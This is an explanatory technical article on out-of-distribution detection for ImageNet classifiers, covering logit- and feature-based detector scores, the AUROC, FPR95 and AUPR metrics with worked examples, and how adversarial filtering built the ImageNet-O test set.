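# Out-of-distribution detection on hard ImageNet test sets: near classes, adversarial filtering and how detectors score

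## What an out-of-distribution detector does

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an image shows something that an image classifier was not trained to recognise. An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, normally with no entry for "none of these". ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled photographs used to train many classifiers, has 1,000 classes, which include triceratops but not Tyrannosaurus rex. Given a picture of a T. rex, a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K still assigns the 1,000 classes probabilities that add up to one, and the largest may well go to triceratops. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) uses the two dinosaurs to show how close an unfamiliar class can be to a familiar one.

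An out-of-distribution detector lets a classifier reject images that belong to none of its classes. It turns the network's response to an image into a single number, the score, and rejects the image if the score falls below a threshold. Depending on the application, the system can then ask for human intervention, move to a safe state or withhold its prediction.

An in-distribution (ID) image shows an object from at least one of the classes in the classifier's training set, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) image shows no object from any of them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) applies this rule to the whole picture, including the background. A photograph of a table knife beside a plate is therefore ID for an ImageNet-1K classifier, even if its label mentions only the knife, because "plate" is one of the 1,000 classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark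 suite for detectors, instead counts an image as OOD if its true label is outside the ID list. The two rules agree on a photograph of a lone T-Rex but can disagree when a photograph shows several objects. The first, stricter rule is fairer for judging errors, because a detector that accepts the knife and plate has a good reason to do so.

Most of the detectors in this field are post-hoc, which means that they work on an already trained network, the backbone, without retraining it. The backbone processes an image x in stages. Its last hidden layer holds a vector of several hundred to a few thousand numbers, the features h. A final linear layer, with weights W and offsets b, converts the features into one number per class, the logits:

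z = Wᵀh + b

The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A detector can compute its score S(x) from any of these quantities. It accepts the image x if S(x) is at least a threshold τ, which researchers commonly set so that 95% of ID images pass. AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR summarize how well the scores separate ID from OOD images. All the scores below are higher for images that look more in-distribution, as in the formulas of Bitterwolf and colleagues. Some papers, including OpenOOD v1.5, print their scores with the opposite sign.

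### Scores that read the logits

The baseline of the field is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the classifier's confidence in its top class:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed softmax confidence as a detection score in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, but they did not claim that it should be taken at face value. The exponential in the softmax can turn a modest lead in one logit into near certainty. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%. They argued instead that confidence tends to be higher still on in-distribution images, and a detector needs only that ordering.

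The ordering gets harder to secure as the list of classes grows. ImageNet-1K contains many classes that look alike, and Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, observe that a classifier then spreads its probability over several of them. A photograph of a dog can get a low confidence merely because the exact breed is hard to tell. Their alternative, MaxLogit, skips the softmax:

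MaxLogit(x) = maxₖ zₖ

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose a photograph of a dog produces a logit of 15 for each of two similar breeds and 0 for the other 998 classes. Its MSP is 0.50. If the T-Rex produces a logit of 9 for triceratops and 0 for everything else, its MSP is 0.89, so MSP ranks the T-Rex as more familiar than the dog. MaxLogit gives the dog 15 and the T-Rex 9, which is the right order.

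Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, take all the logits into account:

Energy(x) = log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

(Strictly, this is the negative of the energy, a term that the method borrows from physics.) The sum behaves like a softened maximum. In the invented example it comes to 15.7 for the dog and 9.1 for the T-Rex. A short derivation by Liu and colleagues ties the three scores together:

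log MSP(x) = MaxLogit(x) − Energy(x)

MaxLogit and Energy both tend to be higher for ID images, so subtracting one from the other cancels part of the difference between ID and OOD images that either score would show alone. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two images and a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. An ID photograph gets an MSP of 1.0, and an OOD picture of a house number gets 0.99. Their Energy scores are further apart, at 11.19 and 7.11.

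Liu and colleagues also argue that Energy follows the probability density of the training images, because training raises the logit of the correct class and so raises the score of familiar images. This argument is weaker than the algebra, because adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes its Energy but not its softmax probabilities or the training loss. The loss alone therefore does not determine the overall level of the logits, which Energy depends on. Higher Energy scores for ID images are an empirical pattern that needs to be checked for each backbone.

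The logits only partly support Energy. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares average logits for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, using ImageNet as the ID set. ID images have the higher top logit, as MaxLogit requires, but OOD images have higher logits on the remaining classes. Energy sums the exponentials of all the logits, so these higher OOD logits work against it, although the effect is small when the top logit leads by a wide margin. MSP loses the overall level of the logits but keeps the gap between the top logit and the rest, so the case against it is less one-sided than the derivation of Liu and colleagues suggests.

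### Scores that read the features

Information is also lost before the logits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the losses from layer to layer. The final layer weights the features to distinguish the known classes, and it can discard whatever doesn't help with that. A backbone with 2,048 features and 1,000 logits has at least 1,048 independent directions in which the features can change without changing any logit. If the unfamiliar part of an image affects the features only in those directions, no score computed from the logits can detect it. The argument is weaker for a common type of vision transformer that has only 768 features, fewer than the number of logits.

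The best-known feature-based detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, a distance that takes into account how widely the data spread in each direction. The method first computes the mean feature vector μₖ of the training images in each class k. It then computes one covariance matrix C, which describes the spread of the features around their class means, pooled over all classes. For a new image with features h, the squared distance to class k is

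Mₖ(x) = (h − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μₖ)

and the score is the negative distance to the nearest class:

Mahalanobis(x) = −minₖ Mₖ(x)

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary less. A T-Rex image gets a low score if its features are far from every class mean, including the mean for triceratops.

Relative Mahalanobis distance adds a correction. It fits one more Gaussian, this time to all training images regardless of class, and subtracts the distance M₀ to that overall distribution:

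Relative Mahalanobis(x) = −minₖ [Mₖ(x) − M₀(x)]

An odd camera angle, for example, may push the features away from both the class means and the overall mean. The subtraction removes this shared part, so the score measures how much better the nearest class fits the image than ImageNet-1K as a whole does. This comparison is useful when an unfamiliar class closely resembles a known one. The drawback is that an image that resembles nothing in ImageNet-1K has a large M₀, and subtracting it raises the score. Mahalanobis++, a newer variant of both methods, first scales every feature vector to length one.

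The k-nearest-neighbours detector (KNN) drops the assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. It scales the features to length one and measures the distance r to the K-th closest training image:

KNN(x) = −r(x)

Bitterwolf and colleagues set K to 1,000. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training images, or 1,200 per class, so an image scores high only if roughly a whole class's worth of training images lies nearby.

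These distances ignore the final layer's weights, which hold what the network learned about which differences matter for telling classes apart. Wang and colleagues designed ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, to use both sources of information. The method has four steps.

1. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most and treats them as the space of normal features. With 2,048 features, Bitterwolf and colleagues keep 1,000 directions.
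2. It measures how much of the new image's feature vector lies outside that space. The length of this part is the residual, R(x).
3. It multiplies the residual by a constant α, the average top logit of the training images divided by their average residual. The product has the scale of an ordinary logit and serves as the logit of an imaginary extra class, "OOD".
4. It applies the softmax to all 1,001 logits. The more probability goes to the extra class, the lower the image's score.

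Wang and colleagues show that this procedure ranks images in the same order as a much simpler expression:

ViM(x) = Energy(x) − α R(x)

ViM is therefore Energy with a penalty for unusual features, so it misses unfamiliar images that have both strong logits and ordinary features.

Activation-shaping methods take another route from features to score. ReAct caps every feature at a limit c, recomputes the logits from the capped features and takes their Energy:

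h′ = min(h, c),  z′ = Wᵀh′ + b,  ReAct(x) = log Σₖ exp(z′ₖ)

The cap c is usually set to trim the largest 1% of activations in the training set. It lowers the score of an image whose logits depend on a few extreme features but barely affects one whose logits depend on many moderate features, so ReAct helps to the extent that OOD images are of the first type. DICE, ASH and SCALE are related methods that modify the activations or remove some of the final layer's weights before a similar calculation.

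Papers group detectors into families differently. Bitterwolf and colleagues call ReAct feature-based because it needs access to the features. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) puts activation-shaping methods in their own group. It compares 21 post-hoc detectors: five use only the logits, four reshape activations or weights, ten use the features, and two, including ViM, combine features with logits.

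### Near and far, new classes and new looks

Near-OOD images come from classes that resemble ID classes in meaning or appearance. For example, a photo of a doughnut is near-OOD for ImageNet-1K, which includes bagels. Far-OOD images, such as close-ups of patterned surfaces, have little in common with any ID class.

The boundary between near-OOD and far-OOD is fairly clear for small datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, so a handwritten digit is far from all of it. ImageNet-1K is so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by the meaning of the labels. Instead, they sorted their test sets by how well existing detectors performed on each and called the harder ones near-OOD. Detectors therefore do worse on near-OOD images in their benchmark partly by definition. Which test sets count as near can also change as detectors improve, even though the resemblance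 between classes, such as doughnut and bagel, does not.

A second distinction is between semantic shift and covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the test images show classes that were not in the training images. The T-Rex is a new kind of object, even in a photograph of the usual ImageNet style. In a covariate shift, the look of the images changes but the classes stay the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a blurry photograph of a dog. The photograph is still ID because it shows a dog, so a detector that rejects it makes a mistake. If the OOD images in a test differ from the ID images in both class and look, a good result does not show which difference the detector picked up.

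Early tests had an extreme form of this flaw. Hendrycks and Gimpel compared small photographs of objects with scenes and random noise, and the first tests of MaxLogit on ImageNet-1K used noise, textures and scenes. Hendrycks and colleagues object in *Natural Adversarial Examples* that some such images stand out by their "local image statistics alone". For example, the relation between neighbouring pixels is enough to distinguish random noise from a photograph. A detector can pass such a test without any information about which objects belong to the 1,000 classes.

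### ImageNet-21K and the WordNet hierarchy

A harder test needs photographs like those in ImageNet-1K, but of unfamiliar objects. The obvious source is ImageNet-21K, the collection of about 21,000 classes from which ImageNet-1K comes (some papers call it ImageNet-22K). Hendrycks and colleagues used it for ImageNet-O, a set of images that fool a classifier. They chose ImageNet-21K because its creators had gathered it in the same way as ImageNet-1K, by searching the web for variations of each class's keywords and having people check whether the results fitted the definition of the class.

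ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, called synsets, and links the sets by relations such as "is a kind of". Each class corresponds to one synset. The links form a hierarchy with general terms above specific ones, and the number of steps between two synsets can be used to measure how close their classes are. This measures closeness of meaning, though, and two objects can look alike without being close in the hierarchy.

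After the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes are removed from ImageNet-21K, some of the remaining classes still contain ID objects. No ImageNet-1K class sits above another in the hierarchy, but an ImageNet-21K class can sit above or below an ImageNet-1K class. For example, ImageNet-21K has a class for the bobwhite quail and ImageNet-1K has one for quail, so every bobwhite is an ID object. Other overlaps don't appear in the hierarchy. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class, yet most of its photographs show German shepherds, which have their own class in ImageNet-1K.

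The keywords within a single synset can also conflict. One ImageNet-1K class carries both the word "orangutan" and the scientific name *Pongo pygmaeus*, which refers only to the Bornean species. A photograph of a Sumatran orangutan fits only the first keyword. Bitterwolf and colleagues do not accept such an image as OOD, because it could have entered the training set under the broader word. They do accept the northern elephant seal, despite its resemblance to the ImageNet-1K class "sea lion", because the two are biologically distinct. Sea lions have external ears, which elephant seals lack.

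Distinctions this fine are hard to automate. A program that could reliably remove every ID object from a set of difficult candidates would itself have to be a strong OOD detector, which is what the test set is meant to evaluate. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a test set can be both clean and challenging only if people inspect its images one by one.

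## How detectors are scored

A test of a detector needs two sets of images. The ID images usually come from ImageNet-1K's validation set, 50,000 labelled photographs that the classifier did not see in training. The OOD images come from one of the test sets. Researchers condense the scores of the two sets into a single number, usually AUROC, FPR95 or AUPR. All three treat the rejection of an ID image as an error, even if the classifier would have put that image in the wrong class. (Under the rival goal of failure detection, such a rejection counts as a success.)

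Nine invented scores are enough to work through all three metrics:

- ID images: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40
- OOD images: 0.97, 0.92, 0.85, 0.30

Three of the four OOD images score higher than most of the ID images, and the fourth scores lower than all of them.

### AUROC

AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. With n ID images xᵢ and m OOD images yⱼ, it is the share of the n × m possible pairs in which the ID image has the higher score:

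AUROC = (number of pairs with S(xᵢ) > S(yⱼ)) / (n × m)

A tie counts as half a correct pair. The five ID images and four OOD images in the example form 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. No ID image scores above the OOD image at 0.97, one scores above 0.92, two score above 0.85 and all five score above 0.30. That makes 8 correct pairs, so AUROC is 8/20 = 40%. Random scores would give 50% on average, so the example shows inverted ranking.

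AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of ID images that the detector accepts against the share of OOD images that it accepts, as the threshold τ moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it equals the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher. AUROC therefore covers all thresholds, including many impractical ones, such as one that rejects half of the ID images.

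### FPR95

FPR95 is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, where "positive" means ID. It uses a single threshold τ, set so that the detector accepts 95% of the ID images. The score is the share of OOD images that the detector also accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

In the example, 95% of five images is 4.75, so the detector must accept all five. The threshold drops to 0.40, three of the four OOD images pass, and FPR95 is 75%. In a large test, a detector with random scores would accept 95% of the ID images and 95% of the OOD images, so the chance level is 95%.

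FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring ID images because they set the threshold. If the ID image at 0.40 had scored 0.20 instead, FPR95 would rise from 75% to 100%, while AUROC would fall only from 40% to 35%. Up to 5% of the ID images can score arbitrarily low without affecting FPR95, but if more than 5% are odd or blurred photographs with low scores, the threshold has to drop to accept some of them.

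### AUPR

AUPR is the area under the precision-recall curve, with OOD images as the positive class here. The detector flags every image that scores below a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector flags. Raising the threshold increases recall and usually lowers precision.

A common way to calculate the area is average precision. Sort the images from the lowest score to the highest, stop at each OOD image, note the precision so far, and average these values:

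AP = (1/m) Σₖ k / rₖ

Here rₖ is the position of the k-th OOD image in the sorted list. In the example the OOD images are in positions 1, 5, 7 and 9, so the precisions are 1/1, 2/5, 3/7 and 4/9. Their average is 57%.

If the scores carry no information, precision stays close to the share of OOD images in the test, whatever the threshold. That share is the chance level of AUPR, here 4/9, or 44%. The same nine scores are therefore worse than chance by AUROC and apparently better than chance by AUPR. The difference is due to the easy OOD image at 0.30, which comes first in the list and contributes a precision of 100%, while the other three average 42%. Without it, AUROC would be 20% and AUPR 32%, against chance levels of 50% and 38%.

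The example's average precision of 57% is also the mean across all possible orders of these nine images. Random scoring gives an average precision equal to the share of positives only when the test is large. In a short list, an OOD image often lands in first place by luck, which gives a precision of 100% at that point. The easy image still has a real effect. If each of the nine images stood for 1,000 images with slightly different scores close to the original, AUPR would be 53%, against a chance level of 44%, and AUROC would still be 40%.

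### Which class counts as positive

"False positive" and "precision" have a meaning only once someone has decided which class is the positive one, and papers differ. Rozumnyi and colleagues use ID as the positive class for FPR95, so a false positive is an OOD image that the detector accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues use OOD as the positive class when they calculate AUPR for ImageNet-O. Swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves AUROC unchanged, because each pair is still either in the right order or not. The other two metrics change, as the worked example shows:

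| Metric | Nine images | 9,000 images | Chance level in a large test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, either class positive | 40% | 40% | 50% |
| FPR95, ID positive (lower is better) | 75% | 75% | 95% |
| FPR95, OOD positive (lower is better) | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| AUPR, OOD positive | 57% | 53% | 44% |
| AUPR, ID positive | 54% | 46% | 56% |

The detector beats chance on both metrics when ID is the positive class for FPR95 and OOD is the positive class for AUPR, but does worse than chance on both when these roles are reversed. The first pair of definitions gives more weight to the low end of the scores, where the easy OOD image is, while the reversed pair gives more weight to the high end, where an OOD image has the highest score of all. A detector can therefore have an FPR95 below 95% or an AUPR above its chance level even if its ranking is inverted.

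An AUPR is nearly meaningless without its definition, because different definitions can give very different values. Bitterwolf and colleagues report two versions, AUPR-S and AUPR-E, for detectors on NINCO, their hand-checked test set of 5,879 images in 64 OOD classes. For MSP on a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the average AUPR-S is 97.2% and the average AUPR-E is 60.2%.

### The chance level and the lowest possible AUPR

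The chance level of AUPR also depends on how many images of each kind the test contains. ImageNet-O has 2,000 OOD images. Hendrycks and colleagues compare them with the validation images of 200 ImageNet-1K classes, at 50 images per class, which makes 10,000 ID images. With OOD as the positive class, the chance level is

2,000 / (2,000 + 10,000) = 16.67%

With all 50,000 validation images, it would have been 3.8%. AUPR values from different test sets are therefore comparable only if the sets have the same proportion of ID to OOD images. AUROC and FPR95 don't depend on this proportion. Doubling the number of ID images without changing their score distribution leaves both the same, apart from random variation.

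Nor does the scale of AUPR start at zero. The worst possible detector for ImageNet-O would flag all 10,000 ID images before the first OOD image. Its precision would start at zero but would rise as the OOD images came in, because no ID images would be left to flag. At recall r it would have flagged 2,000r OOD images and 10,000 ID images, a precision of r / (r + 5). The area under this curve, from r = 0 to r = 1, is

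1 − 5 ln(6/5) = 8.8%

Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, prove the general result. If π is the share of positives, the lowest possible area is

AUPR_min = 1 + (1 − π) ln(1 − π) / π

With π = 1/6 the formula gives the same 8.8%. Chance on ImageNet-O is 16.67%, so AUPR can fall only to 8.8% but can rise to 100%. An AUPR one point below chance is already about an eighth of the way from chance to the worst possible ranking.

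Boyd and colleagues propose a correction that subtracts the minimum and rescales the result, so that the worst ranking gets 0 and the best gets 1. They chose not to use the chance level as the zero point, partly because a negative area seems counter-intuitive. For OOD detection, a negative value would be useful because it would mark a detector that does worse than chance. Under their correction, the chance level on ImageNet-O is 8.6%, so a reader still has to know that level to interpret a score.

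### When AUROC and FPR95 disagree

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 detectors with EVA02-L, a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K. Two of their test sets, IN1k-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k, gave nearly equal AUROC but very different FPR95. IN1k-OOD consists of 50,000 images from 1,000 ImageNet-21K classes that are not in ImageNet-1K. Fi-ImageNet-1k consists of 655 photographs from the ImageNet-1K validation set that turned out to show none of the ImageNet-1K classes.

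| Test set | Best AUROC | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| IN1k-OOD | 83.3% | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 65.0% |

Fi-ImageNet-1k is marginally easier than IN1k-OOD by AUROC but 16.8 points harder by FPR95. These comparisons use the best result among the 21 detectors for each metric on each test set. On IN1k-OOD, GEN, which uses the logits, has the best AUROC, while NAC, which uses the features, has the best FPR95.

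Part of the apparent tie in AUROC comes from ID images in the OOD set. When Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from IN1k-OOD, 32.1% of the clear cases showed an ID object. A good detector gives such images high scores, which counts against it. On the 235 images left after cleaning, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured a best AUROC of 91.3% and a best FPR95 of 35.7%.

Comparing detectors on one test set avoids both complications. With EVA02-L on Fi-ImageNet-1k, ReAct and the Mahalanobis distance have the same FPR95, 66.7%, but their AUROCs are 70.4% and 83.3%. Ignoring ties, AUROC is one minus the share of ID images that score lower than an OOD image, averaged over all OOD images. That average share is 29.6% for ReAct and 16.7% for Mahalanobis. The rejected OOD images contribute little to it, because the FPR95 threshold rejects only 5% of ID images, so at most 5% can score lower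 than a rejected OOD image. The rest comes from the accepted OOD images, which on average outscore 42% to 44% of the ID images under ReAct and only 23% to 25% under Mahalanobis. Both detectors accept the same number of OOD images, but those accepted under Mahalanobis rank closer to the threshold, so a somewhat stricter threshold would probably catch more of them.

The best detector can also differ between the two metrics. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested Swin V2, another vision transformer with ImageNet-21K pretraining, on NINCO. ViM had the best average AUROC, at 89.9%, ahead of ReAct at 88.8% and MSP at 86.3%. By average FPR95, ReAct was clearly the best at 37.4%, and ViM, at 54.8%, was worse than the MSP baseline at 51.1%. FPR95 matters more when the detector has to run at a fixed threshold that accepts nearly all ID images, while AUROC is more useful when the threshold is still undecided.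 AUROC is also the metric that defines an inverted ranking.

The share of rejections that are correct depends on how common OOD images are, so neither number gives it. Rozumnyi and colleagues used 48,365 ID images and 655 OOD images. A threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images rejects about 2,418 of them. With an FPR95 of 65.0%, the detector also rejects about 229 OOD images, so about 9% of the rejected images are OOD. This share is the precision, which is used to compute AUPR, and it would be much higher in an application where half of the input images were unfamiliar.

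### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so an FPR95 measured on it differs somewhat from the rate over all images of the same kind. Rozumnyi and colleagues derive the size of the error for a fixed detector and a fixed threshold. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the detector accepts OOD image i and 0 if it rejects it. The measured FPR95 is the average of the Zᵢ. If p is the true rate and the n images are independent draws, each Zᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p), so their average has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it is 1/4. Taking the square root gives

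standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ 1/(2√n)

The standard error of FPR95 is at most 1.95 percentage points for the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k and 1.12 points for the 2,000 images of ImageNet-O. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, or at most 3.8 and 2.2 points respectively. A small test set makes the estimate less precise but does not systematically raise or lower it.

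Rozumnyi and colleagues also checked this by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 other test sets and measuring FPR95 on every subset. For all eight backbones, the average over the subsets was within 0.13 points of the rate on the full set, and the spread closely matched the formula. The subsets also ranked the 21 detectors in nearly the same order as the full sets, with average rank correlations of at least 0.95. The order of the top detectors is less certain, because on Fi-ImageNet-1k the two best detectors for a backbone are never more than 2.8 points apart, or about one and a half standard errors.

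The formula overstates the uncertainty when two detectors are compared on the same images, because both usually fail on many of the same ones. Only the images on which they disagree can produce a difference. If they disagree on a share d of the n images, the standard error of the difference is at most √(d/n). With 655 images and disagreement on 10% of them, that is 1.2 percentage points. Treating the two results as independent would give up to 2.8 points.

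### Averages over classes and over images

Bitterwolf and colleagues calculate FPR95 separately for each of NINCO's 64 classes and then average the 64 rates. This gives every class the same weight, regardless of how many images it has.

The rates vary enough between classes for this to matter. With the Mahalanobis distance on their best vision transformer, the detector accepts 84% of the doughnuts but only 8% of the long-tailed silverfish, an insect. The average over these two classes is 46%. For the same detector, the average over images would be 16% in a test set of 100 doughnuts and 900 silverfish, and 76% with the numbers swapped. AUROC also depends on class sizes, since its value for a whole test set is the average of the class values weighted by their numbers of images. AUPR has no such simple rule, because the share of positives changes when classes are pooled.

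Neither average is correct in general. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can sample at random from all the concepts a classifier might be given, and they did not choose their classes at random. They therefore recommend publishing the result for each class and the distribution of the results, along with the mean. On the same transformer, for example, MaxLogit lowers the mean FPR95 from MSP's 51.9% to 37.8%, but most of the gain comes from the easier classes. MaxLogit accepts 96% of the cat-faced spiders, compared with 90% for MSP.

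For simple synthetic images, such as all-black or all-white pictures, they suggest a pass-or-fail test, which a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM on this transformer accepts every all-white image. This is a serious fault in a system whose camera might fail, but an average over dozens of classes would hardly show it.

The division into classes also affects the sampling error. If the 5,879 images were independent, the standard error would be at most 0.65 points, but that figure applies only to other photographs of the same 64 classes. With Mahalanobis on the vision transformer, the class rates have a standard deviation of about 30 points. If the classes were a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of their mean would be about 30/√64, or 3.7 points. The results therefore support much firmer conclusions about these 64 classes than about unfamiliar classes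 in general. This difference should be smaller for Fi-ImageNet-1k, whose 655 images belong to 522 classes.

### Picking the best detector for each test set

Many tables, including the comparison of IN1k-OOD and Fi-ImageNet-1k above, list only the best detector for each test set. This is a reasonable way to show that a test set is hard, since a high FPR95 cannot then result from one badly chosen detector. But it overestimates how well a real system would perform, because whoever deploys a detector has to choose it before seeing the unfamiliar images.

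Choosing the best detector for each test set can also change the gap between sets. With this choice, Fi-ImageNet-1k is 16.8 points above IN1k-OOD, the hardest of the other sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues report that the gap shrinks to 12.0 points if they use EVA02-L with relative Mahalanobis++ throughout. That detector matches the best result on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so the 4.8-point difference comes entirely from using a better detector on IN1k-OOD.

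Chance adds a smaller bias, because the lowest of several noisy measurements tends to be below its true value. Rozumnyi and colleagues estimate a standard deviation of 1.86 points for Fi-ImageNet-1k. If 21 equally good detectors had independent errors with that standard deviation, the best result would be about 3.5 points too low on average. The actual bias is smaller because the detectors are all tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated. Choosing the detector on one set of OOD images and reporting its result on another would remove this bias.

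## ImageNet-O: images chosen because they fool a classifier

ImageNet-O is a set of 2,000 OOD photographs that ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, places in ImageNet-1K classes with high confidence. None of them should show an object from those classes. Hendrycks and colleagues built the set by adversarial filtering, searching a large collection of unaltered natural photographs for ones that the network gets wrong. As far as they know, it was the first set of OOD images made for ImageNet classifiers. It is also a clear case of inverted ranking, which this selection method can produce by itself.

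### Construction

The procedure has four steps.

1. Take ImageNet-21K, about 14 million images, and delete the ImageNet-1K classes.
2. Run a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K over the remaining images, and keep those with a high MSP.
3. Go through the survivors by hand and select 2,000 visually clear ones.
4. Choose 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes to supply the ID images for the test.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not give the cut-off for "high" in the second step. ImageNet-1K accounts for about 1.2 million of the 14 million images, which leaves about 12.8 million candidates, and roughly one in 6,400 of these reached the final set. Graduate students did the manual work over several months. They first memorised the ImageNet classes, because many photographs show several objects and an ID object in the background would make an image unsuitable. Bitterwolf and colleagues later still found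 an ID object in 20.2% of the clear cases they inspected.

The 200 ID classes are mostly household objects, tools, musical instruments and food. Only 16 are animals, and none is a dog. The 200-class version of the test should be somewhat easier than one against all 1,000 classes, because it leaves out the easily confused dog breeds.

Hendrycks and colleagues also built a companion set, ImageNet-A, from 7,500 photographs of ImageNet-1K objects that ResNet-50 misclassifies. Those images are ID, so the set tests classification rather than detection, but it shows more clearly how the filter works. For the dragonfly class, they downloaded 81,413 photographs, of which 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452, and picked 80 of those by hand.

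Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidates for ImageNet-A and describe several kinds of error. Classifiers apply some labels too broadly, for example by labelling bicycles and circles as tricycles. They rely on colour and texture, so that one picture was no longer classified as a banana once its colours changed. They also associate a class with its usual background, such as shovels with snow or capuchin monkeys with leafy branches. The researchers suggest that some of these errors may also explain the results on ImageNet-O, though they did not study this. If a network recognises shovels partly by the snow around them, it can confidently label an unfamiliar tool lying in snow as a shovel.

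### Filtering in language datasets

Adversarial filtering came to images from language processing, where researchers use it to remove questions that a model can answer from a superficial cue. A typical example is AFLite, the algorithm of *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020). A language model first turns each item into a vector of features. AFLite then trains many weak classifiers on random parts of the data, tests each on the rest, and deletes the items that most classifiers get right. It repeats this until few items qualify for deletion.

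Hendrycks and colleagues point out that filters of this type remove only the easiest items, whereas theirs keeps only the hardest. This difference has a large effect on ImageNet results. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, AFLite lowered the accuracy of the strongest image classifier by nearly 21 percentage points. On ImageNet-A, the accuracy of DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, fell by about 90 points, to around 2%. The figures come from different models, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

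The difference is only one of degree, because a language filter becomes severe when the filtering model is strong. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to the test items of four language tasks, using 18 models as filters. On one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, only slightly better than guessing.

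### The first results

Hendrycks and colleagues used MSP as the detector and AUPR as the metric, for which the chance level on ImageNet-O is 16.67%.

| Backbone | AUPR on ImageNet-O |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15.23% |
| AlexNet | 15.44% |
| DenseNet-121 | 16.11% |
| ResNet-50 (used for filtering) | 16.20% |
| ResNet-152 | 18.0% |
| Res2Net-152 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-base | 24.8% |

ResNet-50 did slightly worse than chance, as did several networks that weren't used to select the images, including the much older AlexNet. Larger networks did better. ResNet-152, for example, scored higher than ResNet-18. DeiT-base, a vision transformer with no convolutional layers, had the best result, but its score was only a tenth of the way from chance to perfect.

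Changing the detector hardly helped. MaxLogit lowered the AUPR of DenseNet-121 from 16.1% to 15.8% and raised that of ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet, from 20.5% to 20.6%. Over more than ten models, it did slightly worse than MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with the extra task of predicting how an image has been rotated. Earlier work had found this useful for near-OOD images, but the AUPR stayed at 16.2%. A network with an extra output for its own confidence scored 14.3%, below the baseline.

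### Why filtering inverts the ranking

A short derivation explains how a detector can end up below chance on such a set. Suppose that every OOD image y is in the test because its score S(y) was above a cut-off t. AUROC is P(S(x) > S(y)), where x is a random ID image. For x to score higher than y, it must also score above t, since y does. Therefore

AUROC ≤ P(S(x) > t)

The AUROC of the filtering model cannexceed the share of ID images that score above the cut-off t. If only 40% of them do, AUROC is at most 40%, however well the network performs on ordinary images. The ranking is always inverted when t is higher than the median ID score.

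FPR95 fails at an even lower cut-off because its threshold lies near the bottom of the ID scores. If the cut-off t is above that threshold, the detector accepts every OOD image and FPR95 is 100%.

Both results hold only for the network and score used for filtering. A different network gives the same photographs different scores, some below t. Even the ResNet-50 result in the table doesn't exactly match the filtering conditions, because Hendrycks and colleagues tested a model that classifies images into the 200 chosen classes, while the filter kept images that were confidently predicted as any ImageNet-1K class.

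### An illustration with normal scores

A made-up example shows what happens to other models. In it, a detector's scores follow normal distributions with variance 1, with mean 0 for OOD images and mean 2 for ID images. This is a good detector, with an AUROC of Φ(2/√2), or 92%, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

The filter keeps only the OOD images that score above 2.5, which make up 0.6% of the original pool. Their average score is 2.82, higher than the ID average of 2. Only 31% of the ID images score above 2.5, so AUROC is at most 31% by the bound. The actual AUROC is 21.5%, below the bound because many of the OOD images score well above the cut-off.

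A second model is exactly as good as the first on unfiltered images, but its scores for OOD images have a correlation of ρ with those of the first. Its average score on the kept images is ρ × 2.82. With X as the first model's score, its AUROC is

AUROC = E[ Φ( (2 − ρX) / √(2 − ρ²) ) | X > 2.5 ]

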